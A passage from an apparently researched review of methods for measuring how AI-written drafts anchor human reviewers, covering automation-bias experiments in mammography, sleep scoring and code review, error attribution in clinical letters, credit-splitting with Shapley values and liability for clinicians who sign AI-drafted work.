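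### A control group without drafts

Suppose a draft letter omits a drug allergy that the patient mentioned, and 40% of the doctors who edit it leave the allergy out of the final version. If 10% of doctors writing the same letter from scratch also leave it out, the draft raised the omission rate by about 30 percentage points. Without the control group, the hospital would have attributed all 40 points to the draft.

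This comparison has to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong, because an overall average can hide the harm, as it did in the advice experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed. (Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern, though without random assignment.)

A control condition can also show whether reviewers are influenced by something all of an AI's drafts share, such as their style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people who wrote texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or apology letters. Each person wrote some texts alone and edited AI drafts for the rest. According to software that compares writing styles, editing moved the drafts toward the person's own style, but the edited texts remained closer to the AI's style than to the person's unassisted writing. They also resembled other participants' edited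 texts more than the editor's own unassisted writing.

An AI draft contains no evidence about how a particular person writes, so someone who wants to sound like themselves has no reason to move toward its style. But some participants may have chosen to keep the AI's phrasing because it was good enough, rather than been biased by it. Also, nobody wrote the same text both with and without an AI draft. The software compared one person's edited wedding vows with, say, their unassisted apology letter, so part of the distance may come from the change of task.

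Participants rated the texts they had edited and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. Their ratings of the edited texts correlated only weakly with the software's measurements (0.24). If people can miss the AI's influence on their own wedding vows, asking doctors whether a draft influenced them is a poor test of anchoring. The weak correlation could also mean that the software picks up features that people don't care about.

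### Recording a judgment before the draft appears

If researchers know what a reviewer thought beforehand, they can measure how far the AI moved them. For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its answer.

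Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the two parties are. If their errors are independent and neither party tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate weighted average gives the AI this weight:

best weight = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

"Typical error" means the standard deviation of the errors. If the person's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 5, the best weight on the AI's answer is 100/125, or 0.8, so a person with a weight of 0.75 relied on the AI slightly too little. If both typical errors are 10, the best weight is 0.5, so the person should have ended on 50, and the other 5 units of the move toward the AI's answer are anchoring.

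The same calculation works for the radiologist who would have measured a nodule at 14 millimeters, but sees 10 in the draft and writes 11. The weight of advice is again 0.75. If the radiologist and the AI measure equally well, the best answer would have been 12, so 2 millimeters of the 3-millimeter shift were justified and 1 was anchoring. Radiologists can also make the opposite error and give AI predictions less weight than they deserve.

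The measure is unreliable when the person's first answer is close to the AI's. If the person says 40, the AI says 41 and the final answer is 43, the weight is 3, which means very little. Researchers often cap such values or exclude these cases. Averages can also mislead, because someone who adopts half of the AI's answers and ignores the rest has the same average weight, 0.5, as someone who always moves halfway to the AI's answer.

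Recording the first judgment creates a bigger problem because it changes the workflow. A doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may read the draft more critically than one who sees the draft and the case together. A weight measured this way may therefore understate how strongly drafts anchor doctors in clinics where they see the draft before making a judgment.

### Planted errors

Real errors can be too rare to study. If 1% of drafts are wrong and 20 reviewers read 20 drafts each, they will see about four errors in total. Researchers therefore often plant errors in the drafts. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 simulation in which primary care physicians reviewed drafted messages to patients.

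In the classic experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
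|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow the system when it suggested too high a category.

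The readers also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying. If we treat the suggestions as drafts, the very experienced radiologists had a correction rate of about 46% and a damage rate of about 18%. By the break-even formula, their review would improve accuracy only if more than about 28% of the suggestions were wrong. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 51%.

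The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop from 80% to 20% was due to anchoring. The researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually difficult, radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. That could explain part of the drop, though it seems unlikely to explain all of it. Giving half of the radiologists the right suggestion for each mammogram and the other half a wrong one would have avoided this problem.

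Drafts can also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% in these cases. They looked at the cancers less often and for less time. An AI that misses something can therefore make a reviewer miss it too, even if its output contains no false statements. This is a particular concern with drafts, which often leave things out.

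### Two drafts of the same case

Researchers can also randomly assign reviewers to different drafts of the same case and see whether the final versions still differ. For numbers, the result is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = difference between the average final answers / difference between the drafts

Suppose half of the reviewers, chosen at random, get a draft answer of 30 and the others get one of 50. Random assignment should make skill and prior opinions about the same in both groups. If their final answers average 36 and 46, the index is the difference between the averages divided by the difference between the drafts, which is 10/20, or 0.5. An index of 0 means that the draft made no difference to the average, and 1 means that the averages differed by as much as the drafts did.

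An index above 0 doesn't always mean that reviewers made a mistake. They don't know that the researchers chose their draft at random, and moving toward the AI's answer makes sense if the AI is usually accurate. But reviewers could often look up the correct value, such as a dose in the patient's chart. In those cases, an index of 0.5 would mean that many reviewers didn't check.

The index also works for statements. If 95% of final letters mention an allergy when the draft did, but 60% do when the draft left it out, the draft accounts for a difference of 35 percentage points.

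A practical advantage of this test is that nobody has to plant an error. A hospital could randomly choose between drafts from two AI systems it already considers safe, then compare the letters its doctors sign. But the test can't detect errors that both drafts share. If both systems leave out the same follow-up appointment, the final letters will probably leave it out equally often, and the index will look perfect. To detect such errors, the hospital would need a control group of doctors who write letters without a draft.

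Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, used a version of this design. They recruited 300 people with computer-science backgrounds to edit abstracts of 45 published papers for an imaginary conference, and analyzed the work of 297. They randomly assigned each participant to edit either the original abstracts or versions written by GPT-4o, and randomly chose whether to tell the participant which kind they had. Other researchers then decided whether to accept each edited abstract.

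| Draft | Source disclosed to editor? | Average edit distance (characters) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

When editors didn't know the source, they changed the AI's abstracts less. They also found those abstracts somewhat more readable, and the acceptance rates did not differ significantly, so the lighter editing may have been the right response to drafts that needed less work rather than a sign of anchoring. Editors with doctorates were an exception and changed the AI's abstracts more.

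The effect of disclosure is harder to justify by the quality of the text, because the abstracts were the same with and without it. Editors changed human-written abstracts significantly less when they knew a human had written them. Hazra and colleagues suggest this was a social response. The smaller drop in edits to AI abstracts and the rise in their acceptance rate could both be due to chance.

Edit distance can't provide an anchoring index because it measures how far each abstract moved from its own draft. The index requires checking whether the two groups' final abstracts of the same paper make the same claims. Acceptance rates are also hard to compare between human and AI drafts, because reviewers judged each edited abstract against the published original, which the human-draft group had started from.

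### The amount of reliance and the quality of decisions

Moving toward the AI's answer less often is not necessarily an improvement. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. At first, people can't tell which of its answers are right. They accept half of them and get 50% of the questions right. The table shows what could happen with two types of explanation.

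| | AI answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% |
| Explanation A | 30% | 60% |
| Explanation B | 90% | 60% |

Both explanations raise accuracy by 10 points. With explanation A, people accept only correct answers but also reject many correct ones. They are good at recognizing correct answers and should accept more of them. With explanation B, people accept nearly every answer, and the few they reject are all correct. They are more accurate only because they defer to the AI more, and they would do even better if they never overrode it.

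A more accurate AI also gives reviewers fewer answers to correct. If it is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, reviewers could be more accurate than it only if they accept more than 80% of its answers. A hospital that treated a high acceptance rate as a sign of anchoring would be penalizing its reviewers for using a good system.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They point out that the usual definitions can lead to a contradiction. When people with AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But researchers who look at the individual decisions often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong AI answers, which looks like relying on it too much.

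The reliance level is the share of disagreements between the person and the AI in which the final decision follows the AI. Measuring it requires a record of what the person would have answered without the AI.

They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each party is to be right in similar cases. This standard is fairer than the perfect chooser because the ideal decision-maker doesn't know the truth and will sometimes be unlucky.

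Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans. Sixty of the scans are routine, and the AI is right on 80% of those. The other 40 are unusual, for instance because the patient has had surgery, and the AI is right on only 30% of those. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the routine scans and the radiologist on the unusual ones.

| Who makes the final decision | Times the AI's answer prevails | Expected right answers |
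|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's first answer always prevails | 0 | 40 |
| AI's answer always prevails | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 60 | 76 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI 80 times | 80 | 68 |
| Reviewer A (follows the AI on 55 routine and 25 unusual scans) | 80 | 63 |
| Reviewer B (follows the AI on 60 scans at random) | 60 | 52 |

Combining the reviewer's judgment with the AI's could add 16 right answers to the 60 from always following the AI, but Reviewer A adds only 3. Reviewer A follows the AI on 80 scans instead of 60, which loses 8 right answers even if those are the best 80 scans to follow it on. This is the reliance loss, which Guo and colleagues express as a share of the possible gain, here 8/16, or 50%. The other 5 missed answers are the discrimination loss (31%), which comes from following the AI on the wrong scans.

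Reviewer B follows the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so the reliance loss is zero. But Reviewer B can't tell routine scans from unusual ones and would have done better by always following the AI. The discrimination loss is 24/16, or 150%.

The two losses may need different remedies. People who misjudge the AI's overall accuracy may only need to know how often it is right. People who know how accurate the AI is but follow it in the wrong cases may need better information about each case, or a reason to examine it more carefully. Telling Reviewer B to trust the AI less would make no sense.

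The losses also reflect how much a mistake matters. If both parties are equally likely to be right in every case, the expected score is the same at any level of reliance, so relying "too much" causes no loss. But the framework covers only choices between two existing answers. A doctor who rewrites a paragraph has more options, and researchers would need many similar paragraphs to estimate how likely each version is to be right.

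### Showing the draft later

If drafts anchor people, an obvious solution is to show the draft only after the person has done the work. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight professionals who analyze sleep recordings. They marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in about three hours of each patient's night. An AI suggested arousals either from the start or after the professional had finished marking by hand. Each professional worked both ways, with and without explanations of the AI's suggestions.

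Showing the suggestions later led to more accurate totals, which matter most for diagnosis. Scorers tended to count too few arousals, and this undercount was about 24 percentage points smaller when the AI's help came later. But these sessions took about twice as long. The median time rose from 18 to 38 minutes without explanations, and from 36 to 66 minutes with them. Six of the eight scorers preferred getting the AI's help from the start.

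The gain in accuracy is less certain than the increase in time. Each of the four conditions used a different patient's recording, which was the same for all scorers, so some of the apparent effect of timing could be due to differences between patients. When Kraft and colleagues evaluated individual arousals instead of totals, timing made no significant difference.

The manual scores recorded beforehand show that the scorers added many arousal marks and deleted very few after seeing the AI's suggestions. When the suggestions came without explanations, seven of the eight scorers deleted none. Measured against a consensus of human scorers, the eight together gained 101 correct marks but also 273 incorrect ones, and their F1 score averaged 0.57 both before and after the AI's help. So scoring by hand first did not prevent them from accepting many doubtful suggestions.

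The result depends heavily on the answer key. The same changes raised the average F1 from 0.42 to 0.56 when measured against the clinical scoring that the AI was trained on. The AI may have helped scorers find real arousals, or it may have led them to adopt the habits of the people who labeled its training data. Comparing against the consensus can't show which happened, because the consensus came mostly from the same scorers' unaided marks and so favors those marks. The scorers also agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.11.

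Reliance alone is weak evidence of quality, as one scorer's results show. When the AI helped from the start, without explanations, the scorer looked only at the passages it had highlighted and finished in five minutes. Their total was the most accurate of the eight in that condition. When the same scorer used the AI to check their own marks, they added so many of its suggestions that 236 of their 311 marks were wrong by the consensus standard.

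In drafting work, if doctors had to write the whole document before seeing the draft, most of the time saved would be lost. A quicker option is to have the doctor enter a few critical items, such as the diagnosis, new drugs and allergies, before opening the draft. The software could then point out any differences. The draft could still anchor the doctor on the rest of the letter, and a doctor who enters a wrong dose might be reluctant to change it. A hospital could also ask for these entries in only a small random sample of cases, to measure how much drafts influence its doctors without slowing down all of their work.

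### How well the experiments predict ordinary work

Planted errors are usually much more common in experiments than real errors are in actual use. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the test set were wrong. Readers who notice several mistakes may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work, where the AI might be wrong once a week. If so, the experiment makes reviewers look better than they are. The 10 correct suggestions at the start may have had the opposite effect by building trust.

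People who know that researchers are watching them may also be more careful than usual. But they know that no patient will suffer if they make a mistake, so they may try less hard. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

The third objection is that the AI is often fictional, as it was in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. A real AI tends to make mistakes on difficult cases. If researchers plant errors in easy cases, reviewers will catch more of them than they would in practice. But researchers can also invent errors that are more misleading than those of any real system. This objection doesn't apply to the sleep, style and abstract studies, which all used output from real AI models.

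Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. One of those studies found that wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Wrong advice does seem to mislead people, since the effect appears with different tasks and designs, but the exact figures are much less reliable. For example, inexperienced radiologists in other settings may not correct 20% of an AI's errors. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between experienced and inexperienced readers, are probably more trustworthy, because everyone worked under the same artificial conditions.

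An organization can get more realistic figures by planting errors in its own daily work, as long as someone removes any that reviewers miss before the document goes out. Reviewers would have to know that this happens, but not when. The main drawback is that this takes many documents. Estimating a correction rate to within about 10 percentage points requires roughly 100 planted errors. At one error in every 50 drafts, that means 5,000 drafts, or six months of drafts for a hospital that issues 10,000 discharge summaries a year.

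## Attributing an error to the draft, the reviewer or the workflow

Researchers who plant an error know where it came from, but a hospital that finds an error in a signed letter has to work out who introduced it, who could have caught it and who is responsible for it. For example, an AI may write the wrong dose and a doctor may miss it because the hospital's software didn't show either of them the current prescription. Saved drafts can usually show who introduced an error, and experiments can show whether a typical reviewer would have caught it. Responsibility also depends on law and professional rules.

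### Recording origin, detection and repair

For each error, an auditor can record:

- Origin: the first version that contains the error, and anything that made the error likely, such as missing data.
- Detection: who noticed it and when, who handled the document earlier without noticing, and what those people had checked.
- Repair: who corrected it, and whether the correction reached everyone who had the wrong version.

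In an invented case, a patient taking 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day arrives at a hospital. A kidney specialist lowers the dose to 2.5 mg in the prescribing system but doesn't record the change in the notes. The AI that drafts the discharge letter receives only the notes, so its draft lists 5 mg. The ward doctor compares the letter with the notes, finds no contradiction and signs. Before the patient leaves, a pharmacist compares the letter with the prescription and phones the doctor, who corrects the dose. While rewriting the paragraph, the doctor deletes a request for a blood test in two weeks. A month later the family doctor notices that nobody has done the test, and orders it.

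| | Wrong dose | Missing blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | AI draft, written without access to prescriptions | Ward doctor's correction |
| Missed by | Ward doctor, who checked only the notes | Ward doctor, who did not reread the letter |
| Detected by | Pharmacist, before discharge | Family doctor, a month later |
| Repaired by | Ward doctor | Family doctor, who ordered the test |

The auditor traces the wrong dose back from the signed letter. The letter, the draft and the notes all list 5 mg, but that dose was correct when the staff wrote the notes. The error therefore began with the draft, though a better AI with the same notes would have made the same mistake. To prevent another such error, the hospital has to connect the AI to the prescribing system.

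The ward doctor could have detected the error, because the prescription was available in another program. But the hospital had less reason to expect the doctor to check there if it hadn't told doctors that the AI doesn't see prescriptions.

The missing blood test is easier to trace because the request appears in the first signed letter but not in the corrected one. If the hospital had kept only the corrected letter, the auditor would have seen a correct dose and a missing test, and might have blamed the AI for the omission.

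### Who corrected the errors in an X-ray experiment

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) coded errors in this way for one scientist and a team of AI agents, who studied films of nanoparticles at an X-ray facility in three sessions totaling more than 50 hours. The scientist gave instructions in plain language to a lead agent, which divided the work among four others. These ran the instrument, analyzed the data, chose where to measure next and displayed the results. Afterwards, AI models searched the complete message logs for corrections and identified who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. The sessions contained 392 corrections.

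| | Introduced | Caught | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 | 1 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 | 74 |
| Other agents | 145 | 159 | 70 |
| Not credited to anyone | 36 | 0 | 247 |

Depending on the session, 59–68% of corrections involved two or more participants. One participant introduced, caught and fixed the error in only 7–13%. That range excludes corrections where the same message reported both the error and the fix, because no one is credited with the fix in those cases. It also excludes the many corrections that needed no fix because somebody had only made a false statement. Including both kinds, 32–41% of corrections involved just one identified participant.

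The scientist caught 57 errors but fixed only one, so counting only edits would have made the scientist's contribution look negligible. In one case, the scientist noticed on a plot that the measurements were 0.05 mm apart, although the minimum step was set to 0.01 mm. The lead agent had already confirmed the setting, which was correct but had no effect. The agent that chose the measurement positions then fixed the code.

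The coding seems fairly reliable. Two models from a different company each checked all 392 corrections, including who received credit for each step. One confirmed 84% of them and the other 79%. Of the corrections that both confirmed, 58–70% involved two or more participants.

A larger problem is that the logs record only errors that somebody noticed, so they can't be used to calculate a correction rate. The six participants also had more chances to catch one another's mistakes than one doctor has when reviewing one draft. All the data come from a single scientist at a single facility.

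### Where a reviewer's check fails

Recording that a reviewer missed an error doesn't explain why. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced where checking failed. They had 36 people use an AI agent to write short Python functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic check everyone had to run. The study has usable results for 71 of the tasks with a defect.

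| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the mandatory check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have revealed the error, and neither would a test with a canceled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

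In 37 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a defect, they had done some checking of their own, so telling them to check would have been pointless. A list of the requirements that the automatic check didn't cover might have helped in the 23 cases where their checks were too general. It would have done less in the 5 cases where they already had the evidence and misread it.

The second round of tasks also suggests that the kind of checking matters more than whether people check. After seeing their first results, participants were no more likely to do extra checks (91% compared with 92%), but they fixed 51% of the defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better targeted, though practice with the tasks may also have helped.

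An auditor can't tell where a check failed just by asking how confident the reviewer was. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Success also depended on the defect, with rates on individual tasks ranging from 8% to 75%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people respectively. The agent's code was wrong in two thirds of the tasks, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often programmers miss defects at work.

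### Would a different draft or reviewer have helped?

In counterfactual attribution, an evaluator checks whether the final version would have been right if one thing had been different. In the apixaban case, either a draft with the right dose or a reviewer who opened the prescribing system would have prevented the error. The draft and the reviewer are therefore each 100% responsible in this sense, and their shares add up to 200%.

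When an error requires both a wrong draft and a reviewer who misses it, either correcting the draft or catching the mistake in review would prevent it. Each share measures how much one of these changes would help, so the same error can count toward both shares, and they can add up to more than 100%.

The same thing happens with averages. In the earlier allergy example, 40% of final letters left the allergy out when the draft did, compared with 5% when the draft mentioned it. Assuming that no doctor leaves out an allergy only because the draft mentions it, a correct draft would have prevented 35 of every 40 omissions, or 88%. Having another doctor, chosen at random, edit the same incorrect draft would have prevented 60% of the omissions. These shares add up to 148%.

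The result also depends on what we imagine changing. If we replace the AI in the apixaban case with a better one that reads the same notes, the letter still lists 5 mg and the AI's share is zero, but if we replace it with one that can see prescriptions, the share is 100%. When neither a better AI nor a more careful doctor would have prevented the error, for example because nobody recorded an allergy in the chart, both shares are zero and the hospital should look at its workflow.

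In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) use counterfactuals to assign responsibility when an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. They call an error avoidable if a person deciding without the AI would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise. They hold the person responsible for inevitable errors in referred cases, and the AI and whoever designed the referral rule responsible for all other errors.

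The last rule is odd, because referring the case would not have changed the result. Qi and colleagues defend it by arguing that an AI should always consider whether a person could help. The rule therefore reflects a standard of good conduct as well as cause and effect. The scheme also defines avoidable errors as those that referral would have prevented, so it has no category for cases where a doctor would have been right alone but was wrong after reading the draft.

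### Splitting the credit for accuracy

If an organization wants shares that add up to 100%, it can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Suppose a human alone is right on 80% of cases, an AI alone on 85%, and the two together on 88%. With nobody working on the cases, accuracy is 0%. The method adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much accuracy changes when each one joins.

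| | Human adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human joins first | 80 | 8 |
| AI joins first | 3 | 85 |
| Average | 41.5 | 46.5 |

The human gets 41.5 points and the AI 46.5, which add up to 88. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists four conditions that only this method meets: the shares add up to the joint result, interchangeable parties get equal shares, a party that never changes any result gets nothing, and shares from separate tasks can be added together. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the method to a team of three AI agents working on medical questions, which requires a score for every subset of the team.

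The human adds only 3 points to what the AI achieves alone, although the split looks even. A hospital deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs that figure rather than the 41.5. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* similarly distinguishes the AI's value alone from its marginal value, which is what it adds to the information the human already has.

In the diagnostic trial that Sánchez describes, physicians alone scored 74%, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and the two together scored 76%. The Shapley value credits the physicians with 29 of the 76 points and GPT-4 with 47. The physicians get this much credit, even though the joint score was 16 points below GPT-4's own, because the method also counts the 74 points they scored without AI.

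The split also depends on the baseline, which is the score with nobody working. *SAVOIR* (2026) defines the shares so that they add up to the joint result minus this baseline. The baseline is 0% in the example, but tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions gets half of them right, and always answering "healthy" is right for 80% of patients if 80% are healthy.

| Accuracy with nobody working | Human's points | AI's points | Human's share |
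|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.5 | 46.5 | 47% |
| 50% | 16.5 | 21.5 | 43% |
| 80% | 1.5 | 6.5 | 19% |

The human, the AI and their joint work are the same in every row, but the human's share falls from 47% to 19%. A report that gives Shapley shares should therefore state the baseline and the scores used to calculate them.

The Shapley value can't show how the human adds the 3 points. A reviewer who corrects 3 of the AI's 15 errors per 100 cases and spoils no right answers gets the same Shapley share as one who corrects 10 and spoils 7, although their correction and damage rates are very different. The Shapley value is also a poor guide to blame. Qi and colleagues object that using it to divide blame may assign more to those who contribute more to a task.

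### Separating a weak first reading from the response to it

Replacing a person's first draft with an AI's can lower the quality of final decisions, either because the AI's draft is worse or because reviewers respond to it differently. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects. Five radiologists and a commercial AI marked suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women. Four other radiologists then saw one set of marks for each woman, removed or added marks, and made the final decision. The researchers randomly chose whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether to tell the reviewing radiologist the source.

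| | AI alone | Final, AI first | Radiologists alone | Final, radiologist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (cancers detected) | 83.6% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Specificity (healthy breasts cleared) | 71.5% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy | 74.0% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

(The paper's abstract presents 80.8% as the AI's own accuracy, but its results section gives 74.0%.)

Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first, mostly because of the threshold the researchers chose for how suspicious an area must look before the AI marks it. They set it so that the AI would detect about as many cancers as the radiologists. At this setting the AI raised far more false alarms than the radiologists did, and the second readers removed only some of them. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the AI would also have marked fewer cancers.

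To study how second readers behaved, Sossavi and colleagues compared AI and human first readings that were equally right or wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the first reading came from the AI (95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). They conclude that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong AI opinion as a wrong human one, but it was the odds that doubled, not the probability. If readers overturned 40% of wrong human opinions, doubling the odds would mean they overturned 57% of wrong AI opinions, not 80%.

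This difference could arise because the AI and the radiologists made different mistakes, some of which are easier to spot, so it doesn't prove that radiologists are more skeptical of AI. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. The disclosure experiment is better evidence that the source matters. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the AI or a colleague had read first, and in 13.6% when they didn't.

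Greater skepticism would also lead readers to dismiss more correct marks. In 13 readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, but no second reader dismissed one that a colleague had correctly marked. Although the AI and the radiologists detected about the same share of cancers when working alone, the share detected in the final decisions was 5.5 percentage points lower when the AI read first. These figures may not apply to ordinary screening, because 85 of the 220 women had cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in a screening population, and the readers may have been unusually alert.

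### Who answers for the error

Many rules make the person who signs off on work responsible for it. According to *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, clinicians in Australian hospitals remain accountable for how they use an AI's output, while health services take on more responsibility for testing, training and oversight when they officially adopt a system. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that NHS guidance in England requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. Courts apply the same principle when they sanction lawyers for filing citations invented by AI.

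The principle has advantages. A patient knows whom to hold responsible, and the signer has a reason to check the letter. The signer may also be the only person who has both met the patient and read the letter.

The main objection is that signers may have little control over what goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Newspapers mostly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that this account left out the designers, managers and regulators who had made those mistakes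 likely.

Lawton and colleagues expect something similar in medicine, partly because doctors are easier to sue than software companies. To win a product liability claim, a patient has to prove a defect in software that is hard to inspect, and the 1987 law for England and Wales appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. The hospital may pay for a doctor's negligence, but only after the doctor is found to be at fault.

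*Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that calling the AI "advisory" doesn't solve this, because doctors either form their own opinion, in which case the AI adds little, or accept its advice blindly and have little control. This is too pessimistic about drafting, since a doctor can check a dose much faster than they can write a letter. The objection is stronger where checking an answer takes as long as producing it.

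Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

Better records won't settle the dispute. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) points out that a record can show where a judgment came from, but not whether anyone understood and adopted it. Ye suggests that institutions name the decisions that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. In a discharge letter, these might be the diagnosis and any changes to the patient's drugs.

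### How mock jurors assign blame

Jurors' views of a radiologist's mistake can depend on what the AI did. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the AI.

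| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleeding in every version. An AI's warning can reasonably count against someone who ignored it, but how much it should count depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and telling participants about error rates made them more favorable to the radiologist.

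The workflow also affects how much people blame the reviewer. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment with the same hypothetical case. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, while 53% blamed one who read it before and after seeing the AI's result. Both radiologists made the same error, but the second had visibly done more to reach an independent opinion.

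*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, American laypeople rated the doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if the doctor followed the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. German physicians, whose views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended nonstandard care, participants gave similar ratings whether the doctor followed or rejected the advice.

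These cases were hypothetical, and real jurors hear evidence and discuss it. But if courts judge doctors the same way, doctors have a legal reason to accept AI drafts that recommend standard care, even when that care is wrong for the patient.

Jurors also know how the case ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that even laypeople can see an abnormality once someone points it out, and then find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A fairer test is to give the same scan or draft, with the same information and time limit, to other professionals who don't know the outcome. If 90% of them catch the error, the signer was probably careless. If only 10% do, most signers would have missed it too, so punishing this one won't prevent similar errors.

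## Radiology reports drafted by AI

In teaching hospitals, trainees have long written the first version of many reports, which a senior radiologist then checks against the images, edits and signs. An AI system can write that first version instead, or give the trainee a draft to start from.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe how AI drafts X-ray reports at a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area. As soon as an X-ray is complete, the hospital's record system sends it to a server, along with an earlier image for comparison, the reason for the exam and the name of the radiologist who will report on it. The AI writes a draft in about 3 seconds. The radiologist opens a template containing the draft, checks it against the images, edits it and signs. Other doctors use the signed report. The server keeps the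 draft and records how long the radiologist took.

### How researchers score the reports

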